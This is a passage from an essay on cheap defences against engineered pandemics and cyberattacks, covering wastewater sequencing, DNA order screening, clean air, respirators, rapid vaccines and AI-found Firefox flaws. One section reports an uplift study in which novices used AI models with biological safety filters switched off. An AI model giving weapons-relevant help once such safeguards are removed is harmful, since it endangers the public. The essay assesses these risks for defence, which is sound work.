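CASPER, a network SecureBio runs with several partner laboratories, was sequencing wastewater from twenty American cities by October 2025, according to SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* (2025). By March 2026 the network had published 1.3 trillion reads and detected measles 21 times. One detection came from a single case in an area of more than a million people. SecureBio points out that nobody has assessed how many measles cases the network missed. SecureBio had also collected over 16,000 nasal swabs in Boston.

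The network's fastest time from sample to alert was seven days. If infections double every three days, the number of people who have been infected grows about fivefold in that time. Faster laboratories can therefore help as much as more sensitive ones.

Government systems are larger but mostly look for known diseases. The American wastewater system covers more than 1,300 treatment sites serving 147 million people. In January 2026, The Independent's *CDC studies show value of nationwide wastewater disease surveillance* reported that the Trump administration had proposed cutting its budget from about $125 million a year to $25 million. Grimm notes that federal money for such programmes has been limited to targeted tests. In England, UKHSA, the British government's health security agency, announced in September 2026 that it was expanding a programme meant to detect unknown pathogens as well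 as known ones. The programme's new funding is £3 million over two years, or about 3p a year for each person in England.

These budgets look small compared with the possible benefit. *The Case for Sustaining Wastewater Surveillance Capabilities in the U.S* (Nascimento de Lima, Williams and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a system like the American one could bring net benefits of nearly $1,500 per person in the first year of a pandemic similar to Covid. If such a pandemic had a 2% chance of starting each year, the expected benefit would be about $30 per person a year. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, the expected benefit would far exceed the system's cost of roughly 37 cents per person. But the benefit depends on governments responding well to the warning.

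### BioWatch and the problem of alarms

The United States has spent heavily on BioWatch, an alarm system that officials could not use with confidence. The program, which the federal government started in 2003, placed air samplers in more than 30 metropolitan areas. Workers collected the filters and laboratories tested them for a short list of pathogens, a process that took 12 to 36 hours.

BioWatch produced 149 positive results between 2003 and 2014, none of them from an attack. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2015 that the results came from naturally occurring bacteria and that the Department of Homeland Security lacked reliable information about what the system could detect. The department had cancelled a faster, automated version in 2014.

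With about 12 positives a year and one attack every 50 years, there would be some 600 harmless alarms for every real one. A mayor who evacuated the city each time would soon lose the public's trust, but a habit of waiting for more evidence might delay antibiotics past the hours when they would help most in a real attack.

Wastewater sequencing avoids part of this problem. An infection that spreads between people leaves a stronger signal the following week, so a laboratory can check a doubtful result, whereas a cloud of anthrax may pass a sampler only once. Staff also get regular practice with ordinary diseases. In Oregon, tests of stored sewage found measles virus in samples collected about ten weeks before doctors reported the first cases of an outbreak.

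People still have to interpret an alarm. Sewage sequencing has already flagged an engineered fragment derived from HIV that was probably laboratory contamination. Detecting a virus may also reveal little by itself. *Multimodal genomic surveillance for respiratory pathogens at four U.S. international airports* (O'Connor, 2026) reports finding the Covid virus in 98.3% of air samples. Influenza A appeared in only 17.2%, and its frequency closely followed national cases, so those results were more informative.

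The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) asks who should decide whether a strange sequence is contamination or the next pandemic, what threshold should trigger which response, and who has the authority to act. The experience with BioWatch is a reason to settle these questions before buying the equipment.

### Screening DNA orders

DNA suppliers that screen their orders monitor transactions without following people. When an order matches a sequence in a database of dangerous ones, an employee checks who the customer is and why they want it, since some customers, such as a vaccine laboratory, may have a good reason. The company can then fill, refuse or report the order.

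Many large DNA suppliers screen orders voluntarily. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, have said they represent about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. But if 19 of 20 equally large suppliers screen, 95% of ordinary orders get checked, while a malicious customer can avoid the check by going to the twentieth. Screening also costs money and delays some orders, so a supplier that doesn't screen can undercut the others. This is the main argument for a legal duty on every supplier, and on the makers of machines that let laboratories print their own DNA.

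By early 2026, neither the United States, the United Kingdom nor the European Union had a law in force that required every supplier to screen:

- In the United States, a 2024 framework told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. A Senate bill introduced in early 2026 would make screening compulsory for suppliers.
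- The British government published screening guidance in October 2024, but following it is voluntary.
- The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states before it becomes law.

Screening creates two secrets. A drug company doesn't want outsiders to read its orders, and the people who maintain a database of dangerous sequences don't want to hand out copies. SecureDNA, a Swiss non-profit foundation, offers a service that protects both. The supplier's software cuts an order into short pieces and turns each piece into a number, *h*. It then chooses a random number *r* and exchanges messages with SecureDNA's servers, which hold a secret number *k*:

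1. The supplier sends *h*ʳ, which tells the servers nothing useful because they don't know *r*.
2. The servers raise this to the power *k* and return *h*ʳᵏ.
3. The supplier's software undoes *r*, leaving *h*ᵏ.
4. The database holds each dangerous piece in the same form, also raised to the power *k*, so a dangerous piece produces a match.

The calculation uses arithmetic in which nobody knows a practical way to find *k* from *h*ᵏ. Several servers each hold part of *k*, so no single operator can decode the database.

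Cryptographic screening hides orders from the screening service but not from the supplier, which has to know the sequence to make it. Someone must also decide which sequences go into the database and which laboratories may order them. Cryptography makes this central control less intrusive, but the people who make these decisions still determine who can get which sequences.

### Can surveillance be provably beneficial?

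In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Nielsen considers whether similar protections could apply to surveillance in general. He responds to Bostrom's proposal for preventive policing by asking whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect and suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's, including privacy and the freedom to develop most technologies. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees. Some would be mathematical proofs, but others would have to be practical safeguards, because no proof can cover everything people do.

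He is somewhat encouraged that technology companies seem to have done little harm with the data they hold. He writes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about the median citizen. He also notes that most surveillance systems have little outside oversight and rarely divide the work among organisations with different motives, so some improvements should be easy.

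A sceptic might be less encouraged by either fact. Apple can't imprison its customers, as Nielsen acknowledges, and they can buy another phone. Surveillance agencies may lack oversight because the people who run them prefer it that way, and if so, better designs won't be adopted just because they exist. Nielsen leaves the design for later work, but cryptographers and statisticians have developed two tools that might help with it.

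A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, have different colours. He hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You then say whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red. A DNA supplier could in principle use a similar proof to convince an inspector, without showing any orders, that it had screened every order in its records. The proof wouldn't cover orders missing from the records, so the inspector would still need a way to check that the records were complete.

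*Differential privacy* protects individuals by adding randomness to data. For example, a health department could ask people whether they have a fever and tell each to toss a coin before answering. Those who get heads tell the truth, and those who get tails toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. If a share *p* of people have a fever, the expected share of "yes" answers is

0.25 + 0.5*p*

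If 30% say "yes", the department can estimate that 10% have a fever. But it can't be sure whether any particular person has one, because people without a fever also say "yes" a quarter of the time.

This works for an epidemic but not for finding a plotter. Among a million people, one plotter who answered by the same rule would raise the expected number of "yes" answers from 250,000 to 250,000.5, while chance alone typically moves the total by more than 400. More data would not help, because the method is designed to prevent anyone from picking out an individual.

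### Who acts on the alarm

Both tools limit what a watcher learns, but someone still has to decide how to respond. Sometimes the person at risk can act. During the pandemic, the contact-tracing app for England and Wales let phones exchange random codes over Bluetooth. When a user tested positive, other phones checked whether they had been nearby and, if so, warned their owners, without the government learning who had met whom. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) estimated that the app prevented between 284,000 and 594,000 cases in about three months, depending on the method. This is good evidence that private warnings can work when many people choose to act on them.

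At other times officials have to identify people. In August 2025, sewage in Mesa County, Colorado, tested positive for measles about a week before doctors confirmed two cases. The Independent reports that health officials then traced 225 contacts of those two patients and found five more cases. They watched only a few hundred people, for a limited time and after the disease had been found. Environmental monitoring can make such tracing more focused and reduce the temptation to track everybody.

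A lone plotter who uses lawful materials is much harder to find. Testing sewage won't reveal him until after the attack, and a list of forbidden goods doesn't help if he buys nothing on it. Sellers can report unusual purchases, as European rules on explosive ingredients require, but most of these purchases are innocent. Before Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, customs officials had passed his name to the security service because of a small purchase from a Polish chemical supplier. The service did not follow it up in time. The official inquiry concluded that the service could have become aware of him before the attack, but found no grounds for saying that it could and should have stopped him.

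Ordinary policing catches some plotters through informants, tips from relatives and court-approved searches, without watching everyone. Finding nearly every lone plotter would apparently require mass surveillance, because he differs from a hobbyist in what he says, reads and intends. Encryption could hide that evidence from people until software flagged it, but the software would still have to examine everyone's private life. Societies that refuse such surveillance have to accept that some people will attempt attacks, and the outcome will then depend on defences that work without identifying the attacker.

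## Masks, clean air and vaccines against engineered pandemics

Air filters, masks and germicidal lamps work against pathogens that nobody has identified. If these defences were good and cheap enough, a society could protect itself without knowing what an attacker had released.

*Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* (Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues, 2025) argues for cleaning indoor air because the most contagious diseases tend to spread through the air and people spend about 90% of their time indoors. It also argues that filters that are already running reduce infections from people who do not yet feel ill, and that installing them, unlike stockpiling a particular vaccine, does not reveal to attackers which pathogens the defenders fear most.

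### How much transmission has to stop

Let *R* be the reproduction number when nobody is immune and there are no defences. If defences prevent a share *c* of the infections that would otherwise occur, each infected person infects *R*(1 − *c*) others on average. The outbreak shrinks when this is below one, which means that

*c* > 1 − 1/*R*

| *R* without defences | Cut in transmission needed |
|---|---|
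| 3 | 67% |
| 6 | 83% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 18 | 94% |

The original strain of Covid had an *R* of about 3. Estimates for measles usually run from 12 to 18.

A smaller cut that leaves *R* above 1 doesn't stop an outbreak, but it slows the spread and gives people more time to respond. If *R* is 3, one case leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If defences halve *R* to 1.5, it leads to about 58. In the standard model, where people mix at random, the outbreak eventually infects about 94% of the population when *R* is 3 and 58% when it is 1.5.

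Several modest defences can together cut transmission sharply, because their effects multiply. In his reply to *AI 2027*, Buterin guesses that better air could reduce transmission fourfold, rapid testing threefold and a general boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce it 18-fold, which he considers enough to stop even measles. That would only just be enough at the top of the usual range for the number of people each measles case infects when nobody is immune. If better air only halved transmission, the total reduction would be ninefold and measles would spread.

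The multiplication also works only if the defences cover the places where people infect each other. Suppose a quarter of infections happen at home and nobody cleans the air there. Even perfectly clean air everywhere else would cut transmission by only 75%. Stopping a disease with an *R* of 6 by clean air alone would require equipment in places that account for at least 83% of infections.

Early studies of ultraviolet lamps in schools suggested that the lamps prevented measles, but later studies did not find the same effect. Lerner and colleagues report that researchers have since attributed this to the same children infecting each other in places without lamps, such as school buses. Homes are a larger gap in coverage, and current plans often leave them out. For example, the simulations in MRC-IDE's *Blueprint final report* put lamps only in non-household settings.

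### Would the 2042 scenario work?

In Buterin's story about a virus in 2042, the 60% of people who mask and isolate lower the reproduction number to 0.4*R* at best, so clean air must first bring *R* below 2.5 for the outbreak to shrink. That means cutting *R* by 58% if it starts at 6 and by 75% if it starts at 10. Even these figures assume that the 60% neither catch nor spread the virus and that everybody mixes at random.

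In practice, people who test positive have often infected somebody already. If the 60% infect half as many others as they otherwise would, and are still as easy to infect, transmission falls by only 30%. Clean air then has to bring *R* below 1.43, which means a cut of 76% if *R* starts at 6, or 86% if it starts at 10.

Assuming random mixing is also optimistic, because people who ignore the tester may well share homes, workplaces and churches with others who ignore it. If 70% of their contacts are with each other, the threshold is again 1.43, even if everyone else behaves perfectly. The scenario is arithmetically possible, but for a very contagious virus, clean air has to provide most of the reduction in transmission.

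### Reusable respirators

Surgical and cloth masks fit loosely, so some air leaks around the edges. *Elastomeric Respirators for COVID 19* explains that a respirator seals against the face and makes the wearer breathe through its filter. The N95 is the familiar disposable type. An elastomeric respirator has a reusable, flexible facepiece and replaceable filters.

American workplace rules assume that a properly fitted half-face respirator, whether disposable or elastomeric, cuts the wearer's exposure to airborne contaminants to a tenth. The benefits measured in use have been smaller. In an American trial with about 2,400 health workers, those told to wear N95s near patients caught confirmed influenza in 8.2% of the seasons they worked, against 7.2% for those told to wear medical masks. In a trial across 600 villages in Bangladesh, a campaign raised proper mask-wearing from 13% to 42%, and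 confirmed symptomatic Covid fell by about 9%. Neither trial tested elastomeric respirators, but both show that a laboratory rating is a poor guide to the effect of giving people masks.

Respirators protect people less than their filtration rates suggest, partly because people take them off. Somebody who wears a respirator that blocks 90% of particles during 60% of their exposure inhales 54% fewer particles than without it. A perfect respirator worn for the same hours would raise this only to 60%, so a comfortable design that people keep on may be better than a more efficient one. Many older elastomeric respirators also let exhaled air out through an unfiltered valve, so they protect the wearer better than the people nearby.

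The cost case for reusable respirators is very strong. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*, a reusable respirator costs $20 to $40, against about $1 for an N95, but can last a worker for thousands of shifts. In storage, the facepiece often lasts ten years and the filters five. A stockpile takes up about 1.5% of the warehouse space of an equivalent supply of N95s. *Numbers unmasked* (2008) reported draft federal guidance that put the cost of protecting one health worker through an influenza pandemic at about $240 with 480 disposable respirators or $40 with one reusable respirator.

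The Center for Health Security's *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators* (2024) recommended that the US government stockpile respirators for essential workers, starting with 200,000 for about $10 million, or $50 each. At that price, equipping 50 million workers would cost $2.5 billion. Such a stockpile could be worthwhile even if it barely changed the reproduction number. In a very lethal pandemic, many people might die because the staff who supply water, electricity and food were ill or afraid to go to work. Respirators would let those staff keep working whatever the rest of the population did.

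### How filters and lamps clean a room

If an infected person gives off virus at a steady rate *E* in a room of volume *V*, and the air mixes well, the concentration settles at

*C* = *E* / (*V* × *n*)

Here *n* is the number of air changes an hour. Filters and lamps remove or inactivate the virus without bringing in outdoor air, so engineers express their effect as *equivalent* air changes. Going from two to twelve an hour cuts the concentration of virus in a room by 83%.

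Cutting the inhaled dose sixfold may cut the risk of infection by less than sixfold. If people inhale an average of *d* infectious doses during a visit, a common model puts the chance of infection at 1 − e⁻ᵈ. Cutting *d* from 0.3 to 0.05 lowers the chance from 26% to 5%, but cutting it from 3 to 0.5 lowers the chance only from 95% to 39%. So air cleaning reduces the risk by a smaller proportion when somebody spends a long time with a highly infectious person, as carers and spouses do.

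The simplest upgrade is a finer filter in a building's existing ventilation system, but many systems have fans too weak to push enough air through it. Lerner and colleagues cite a simulation of measles in schools in which one common filter upgrade cut the risk by 28%. HEPA filters, which are much finer and capture at least 99.97% of the hardest-to-trap particles, cut it by 33%. In the same study, unvaccinated pupils with HEPA filters, extra ventilation and powerful portable air cleaners still faced 30 times the risk of vaccinated pupils in an ordinary school.

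Portable air cleaners work without a building's ducts. A typical one provides ten equivalent air changes an hour in a 15-by-15-foot room with an 8-foot ceiling. People can build one for under $100 by taping several filters to a box fan, and it can match or outperform commercial models. Electricity and new filters cost about $80 to $90 a year. The drawbacks are bulk and noise.

Ultraviolet lamps damage viruses instead of trapping them. Conventional germicidal lamps can burn skin and eyes, so installers aim them across the upper part of a room, and air currents then carry the virus through the beam. In hospital rooms, these lamps have inactivated tuberculosis bacteria as fast as 24 air changes an hour would remove them. They need ceilings above 8 feet and careful installation.

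*Far-UVC* lamps use a shorter wavelength, usually 222 nanometres, that barely penetrates living cells in the skin and eyes but passes easily through something as small as a virus. They can therefore shine on occupied parts of a room. *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues, 2022) tested the lamps against airborne bacteria. According to Lerner and colleagues, they achieved the equivalent of 35 air changes an hour within the stricter international exposure limit and 184 within the current American one.

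Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues (2024), in *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus*, tested lamps in a room where Columbia University staff were cleaning mouse cages, rather than in a chamber. The cleaning releases a mouse virus into the air that is harmless to humans and somewhat harder to inactivate than influenza. The researchers ran four lamps in alternate weeks for four months and found 99.8% less infectious virus in the air when the lamps were on.

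The size of the effect is less certain. The result is equivalent to 14,800 air changes an hour if the air was perfectly mixed, but air mixed poorly in that room. One adjusted estimate is 1,480, with a plausible range that goes down to 200. Measurements from a small benchtop chamber would also imply much brighter light than the instruments in the room recorded, and Buonanno and colleagues could not fully explain why. Even 200 air changes an hour would be far more than ventilation normally provides. The experiment measured virus in the air and did not measure how many people fell ill.

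Evidence on long-term safety is encouraging but thin. Lerner and colleagues found only one long-term study in humans. It followed six eye doctors exposed for an average of 6.7 hours a week over a year and found no harm to their eyes or eyelids. Hairless mice exposed for 66 weeks showed no obvious skin abnormalities, but a laboratory study of human retinal cells found signs of DNA damage. The lamps also produce ozone, which can react with other chemicals to form harmful particles. Buonanno and colleagues saw no change in ozone, but they did not expect any because their room had 36 air changes an hour. Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter*, tested commercial lamps in a conference room with only 1.3 air changes an hour, which is a fairer test of an ordinary office.

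### What happened in care homes

Air that contains less virus should mean fewer infections, but the largest recent trials in care homes found little or no benefit.

Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues tested conventional ultraviolet appliances, not far-UVC, in four Australian care homes (*Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*). They divided each home into two zones, switched the appliances on in one zone for six weeks, then swapped, and repeated this for over two years. Zones averaged 3.81 respiratory infections per period with the appliances on and 4.17 with them off, a 9% reduction (95% confidence interval from a 23% reduction to a 9% increase). An analysis that the researchers added afterwards found a statistically significant 12% reduction in weekly infections. Michael Klompas, a Harvard researcher quoted by Facilities Dive, concluded that the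 data so far show "a limited impact on preventing infections".

A larger English trial tested portable HEPA filters in 91 care homes with 1,158 participating residents. Researchers gave 47 of the homes filters for communal areas and up to 16 bedrooms for one winter, and found no difference between these homes and the others in respiratory infections, hospital admissions or staff sickness. The University of Bristol's *Portable air filters don't cut infection rates in care homes*, published in July 2026, advises homes not to buy portable filters to reduce infections.

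Critics replied that the filters had hardly been running. According to CIDRAP News' *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*, the researchers counted a home as compliant if its filters were on at least 20% of the time, and staff mostly used the lowest setting because of the noise. Two air-quality scientists independently calculated that the filters provided one or two air changes an hour, compared with the five that American guidelines recommend. One resident kept switching off the nearest filter to save electricity. The paper acknowledged low adherence, although the university's press release had described compliance as high.

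If a room already has two air changes an hour, a filter that adds one cuts the concentration of virus by a third. If the filter runs for only a fifth of the time, the average cut is about 7%, and a trial of this size would be unlikely to detect the effect. The trial is therefore poor evidence about what strong filtration can do, though it is good evidence about how busy staff use noisy filters that their organisation gives them. A plan to protect a whole country with portable filters would probably face similar problems.

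The Australian appliances ran continuously during the active periods, so noise and switched-off machines don't explain the result there. But they were only in corridors, dining rooms and other shared areas, so residents could still catch a virus in their bedrooms from the staff who washed and fed them. Even a 23% cut, the optimistic end of the range, would by itself stop only a disease with an *R* below 1.3.

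Trials in single buildings may understate what national coverage would do. Filters in one home don't stop a nurse from catching influenza on a bus and bringing it in, whereas filters in most shared spaces would reduce the number of infected people arriving. If *R* were 1.2, a 20% cut in transmission everywhere would end the outbreak, although the same cut in a single home might prevent only about a fifth of its infections. Wide coverage therefore helps against mild diseases, but it doesn't close the gap between the effects seen in these trials and the 67% or 83% cut that a dangerous pandemic might require.

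Trials of far-UVC itself would be more informative. One in Nova Scotia, described in *Far-UVC Light Devices in Long-term Care Facilities to Reduce Infections*, compares far-UVC with placebo lights, though again only in common areas. A trial run by Vejle Hospital in Denmark enrolled 635 people and finished in April 2025, but its registry entry, *Far-UVC and Infections in Long-term Care Facilities*, listed no results a year later. Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* explains that such trials are scarce because a manufacturer that paid for one would also help its competitors sell lamps.

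### What national coverage would cost

American commercial buildings, which include schools, hospitals, offices and shops, had about 97 billion square feet of floor space in 2018. The table gives rough costs for covering all of that space, based on the unit prices above. The estimate for home-made cleaners assumes 8-foot ceilings, ten equivalent air changes an hour and three cleaners per 1,000 square feet.

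| Defence | What it covers | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reusable respirators at $50 | 340 million people | $17 billion, plus new filters every five years |
| Home-made air cleaners | 97 billion square feet | $29 billion to build and $25 billion a year to run |
| Cheapest upper-room ultraviolet lamps | 97 billion square feet | $50 billion to $190 billion a year |
| Far-UVC lamps | 97 billion square feet | $1 trillion to $1.9 trillion a year |

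The far-UVC row uses an estimate from Lerner and colleagues of $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 1,000 square feet. They estimate that the cheapest conventional lamps cost a tenth to a twentieth as much. None of the figures includes homes, and the figure for home-made cleaners excludes the labour of building and maintaining nearly 300 million of them.

The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid would cost the United States about $16 trillion. If a pandemic like Covid has a 2% chance of starting each year, the expected loss is about $320 billion a year. Home-made air cleaners that lasted five years would pay for themselves if they prevented about a tenth of that loss, even without counting the colds and influenza they might prevent. Far-UVC lamps everywhere would cost more than the entire expected loss.

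The comparison is less discouraging for far-UVC than it looks, because not every warehouse needs lamps. If a fifth of the floor space accounted for most of the risk, covering it would cost $200 billion to $400 billion a year, and a tenfold fall in price would cut that to $20 billion to $40 billion. *Are far UVC interventions overhyped* quotes an assessment by two research groups that current systems cost too much to deploy at scale, though there are reasons to think the price can fall significantly. Conventional ultraviolet is already cheap by comparison. The same post cites an unpublished estimate that it costs about $14 per equivalent air change, against $136 for ventilation.

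Filters are still sensible where a moderate improvement in air quality is enough. *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks* describes filtration as relatively cost-effective up to 8 to 12 equivalent air changes an hour and favours ultraviolet light above that. Early detection would add comparatively little to the cost, about $100 million a year in Grimm's proposal.

Masks and basic air cleaning are cheap by the standards of national defence, but they can cost far more than the attack they defend against. A group that spent $10 million on a pathogen could force a country to spend thousands of times as much on clean air.

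### Vaccines within 100 days

The British government launched the 100 Days Mission in 2021, when it chaired the G7 group of rich countries. The mission aims to have tests, treatments and a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, leads the vaccine work.

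For Covid, the same process took 326 days from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to the first authorisation of a fully tested vaccine. The table divides that time into stages, following whichever of Moderna and Pfizer was ahead in each, and shows how preparation could shorten them.

| Stage | Days for Covid | How to shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Design the vaccine | 2 | Study each family of viruses in advance |
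| Make the first doses and inject the first volunteer | 63 | Keep factories and materials ready |
| Test safety and dose in small groups | 133 | Reuse safety data from similar vaccines |
| Test protection in tens of thousands of people | 105 | Approve trial sites and plans in advance |
| Review and authorise | 23 | Let regulators examine results as they arrive |

Designing the vaccine was already very fast. Most of the time went on showing that it was safe and effective, and the large trials alone took longer than 100 days. To meet the target, regulators would probably have to authorise a vaccine for the people at greatest risk based on immune responses and early results, while a larger trial continued. That may be reasonable for a disease that kills a third of the people who catch it, but it would be harder to justify for healthy children facing a mild disease.

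Preparation can allow vaccination to start within days of an outbreak being declared. In 2025, Uganda began vaccinating contacts of patients with Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, in a trial four days after declaring an outbreak, because researchers had already developed a candidate vaccine and had doses in the country. The outbreak ended with 14 confirmed and probable cases, too few to show whether the vaccine worked. However, an attacker could choose a pathogen that has no candidate vaccine.

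Widespread protection also takes time after a vaccine is authorised, because manufacturers have to make billions of doses and people have to accept them. A year after the first Covid vaccine was authorised, only about half of the world's people had received a dose, and in low-income countries fewer than one in ten had.

The United States has meanwhile cut its support for the fastest method. In May 2025, the health department cancelled an award of about $590 million to Moderna for vaccines against bird flu and other influenza strains with pandemic potential, and three months later it began winding down other mRNA projects. Before the cancellation, it had already announced a $500 million programme for vaccines made from inactivated whole viruses, an older technology, with trials planned for 2026. In December 2025, CEPI kept one Moderna project going by offering up to $54 million, less than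 a tenth of the cancelled award, for the final trial of the company's bird flu vaccine.

### How much AI helps a novice attacker

Vaccines and barriers have to keep up with attackers, and AI may increase the number of attackers. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

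Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public experiment on whether AI help carries over to laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a series of tasks that resemble parts of a virologist's work. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models from mid-2025 with the developers' biological safety filters switched off.

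Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, which was the main measure, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). But the people with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Pooling the results across tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

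The result is evidence against the claim that AI in mid-2025 could turn an untrained person into a competent virologist. AI may still have helped, because with only nine successes in total, the experiment could have missed a doubling of the success rate. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which most would-be attackers lack, but no expert colleagues, which a cult or a state might supply. The trial also didn't measure how much AI helps people who already have training. Models have improved since then, so the result is best treated as a baseline, and biosecurity officials would be wise to repeat the experiment with each new generation of models.

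### Can barriers hold until a vaccine arrives?

Suppose a laboratory recognises a new virus when 1,000 people have it, and infections double every three days. If nothing slowed the growth, the virus would infect everyone on Earth in about 70 days. Real epidemics slow down as they run out of people to infect, but a vaccine authorised on day 100 would still come too late for most people. The argument that attack outpaces vaccines rests on this timing. A designed pathogen might also evade the first vaccine, and developers would then have to start on another.

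Barriers change this calculation even when they cannot stop the outbreak. If they stretch the doubling time to ten days, 1,000 infections become about a million by day 100, or one person in 8,000. This requires a smaller cut in transmission than the table of thresholds might suggest. If people pass the virus on about five days after catching it, doubling every three days corresponds to an *R* of about 3.2 and doubling every ten days to about 1.4, so barriers need to prevent some 55% of infections. Masks, moderately clean air and voluntary isolation might achieve that together, although the care-home trials are a reason not to assume so. For a virus with an *R* of 10, barriers would need to prevent about 86% of infections to reach the same ten-day doubling time.

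Barriers therefore do work without any knowledge of the pathogen, but only against pathogens that spread through shared air. Filters do little against one that spreads by touch, food or insects. Mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, might also persist outdoors. For airborne diseases, the technology already exists in some form, and respirators are cheap enough to buy now. But no country has yet shown that it can provide clean air in enough of the places where people infect each other, including their homes.

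## Software defence after AI learned to find flaws

Software should be one of the easiest fields in which to make defence cheap and widespread, because a repair can be copied for almost nothing, whereas every room needs its own air filter. Software also offers the most direct recent evidence, because in 2026 AI models found thousands of flaws in programs that much of the world relies on, and the maintainers of those programs had to try to keep up.

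### The life of a flaw

A *zero-day vulnerability* is a flaw that a program's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed. Ideally, the person who finds it reports it privately to the maker. In Help Net Security's *Behind the scenes of cURL with its founder* (2025), lead developer Daniel Stenberg explains what happens after such a report at curl, a free data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices.

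A team of seven maintainers, the people who look after the code, checks each report. In 2025 they received three or four a week, and most did not identify a security problem. When a report does, the team works out with the reporter how serious the flaw is and writes a fix, or patch. It usually announces the flaw with the next regular release, at most eight weeks later. A visible patch can point attackers to the flaw, so the team adds patches for serious flaws to the public code only about 48 hours before a release.

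The release protects only the devices it reaches. Companies that build curl into cars or televisions have to add the new version to their own products, and then the owners have to install it. A flaw can therefore remain dangerous on some devices for years after it has been fixed.

These delays matter more as finding flaws gets easier. If attackers have a 1% chance each day of finding a particular flaw themselves, they have a 13% chance of finding it within 14 days and a 60% chance within 90. If AI raises the daily chance to 10%, they have a 77% chance within 14 days and are almost certain to find it within 90.

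### When more searching helps attackers

Attackers and defenders can both use AI to search for software flaws. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that growing investment favours attackers first and defenders later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of the other side. If defenders fix everything they find before anyone can exploit it, attackers can use only the flaws that they found and the defenders missed. On average, that leaves them

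100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If defenders fix only a share *f* of what they find, attackers have 100 × *p* × (1 − *f* × *p*).

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable by attackers if defenders fix all they find | Usable if defenders fix one in eight |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 80 |
| 99% | 1 | 87 |

If defenders fix everything they find, extra searching helps attackers until half the flaws have been found, and helps defenders after that. Even when 99% have been found, attackers still have a 63% chance of holding at least one usable flaw, which may be all they need for an attack.

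In the last column, defenders fix one flaw in eight, which is close to the share in the largest recent programme. At that rate they never gain the advantage, and cheaper searching helps attackers.

The defenders' eventual advantage also depends on companies investing in security. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which is about organisations that are slow to adopt new defences, points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result assumes this investment. An attacker who spends any amount has the advantage over a defender who spends nothing.

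The example also assumes that the two sides search independently. If they use similar AI models, they will probably find many of the same flaws. This helps defenders who search first and fix quickly, because attackers who search later will find few flaws that the defenders haven't already fixed. It doesn't help defenders who have a long list of known flaws and nobody to fix them.

### What Mozilla found in Firefox

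Mozilla's Firefox web browser is the best example so far of AI helping defenders. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla then tried an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, which it released in April 2026.

Part of the twelvefold increase may be due to something other than the change of model, since Mozilla's team had more practice by the second search and may have searched more of the code. Still, 271 is a remarkable number of flaws to find in a program that specialists had attacked and repaired for two decades. Mozilla wrote that a single such flaw would have been a "red-alert" in 2025.

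Mozilla used to assume that it could never remove every exploitable flaw, so it aimed to make attacks too expensive for most people. Automated tools missed flaws that an expert could find by reading and reasoning about the code, so a skilled attacker could spend months looking for just one. If AI can find everything the expert can, the attacker no longer gains much from those months. Mozilla also saw no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. It concludes that a well-organised program has a finite number of flaws, that people can find them all, and that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively."

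It is impossible to tell from the 271 fixes alone how many flaws remain, but a second, independent search of the unrepaired version could provide an estimate. If it found 200 flaws, and 100 of them were among the 271, the first search would have caught about half of the flaws that such methods can find, for a total of around 540. If nearly all 200 were among the 271, Mozilla's optimism would look much better founded.

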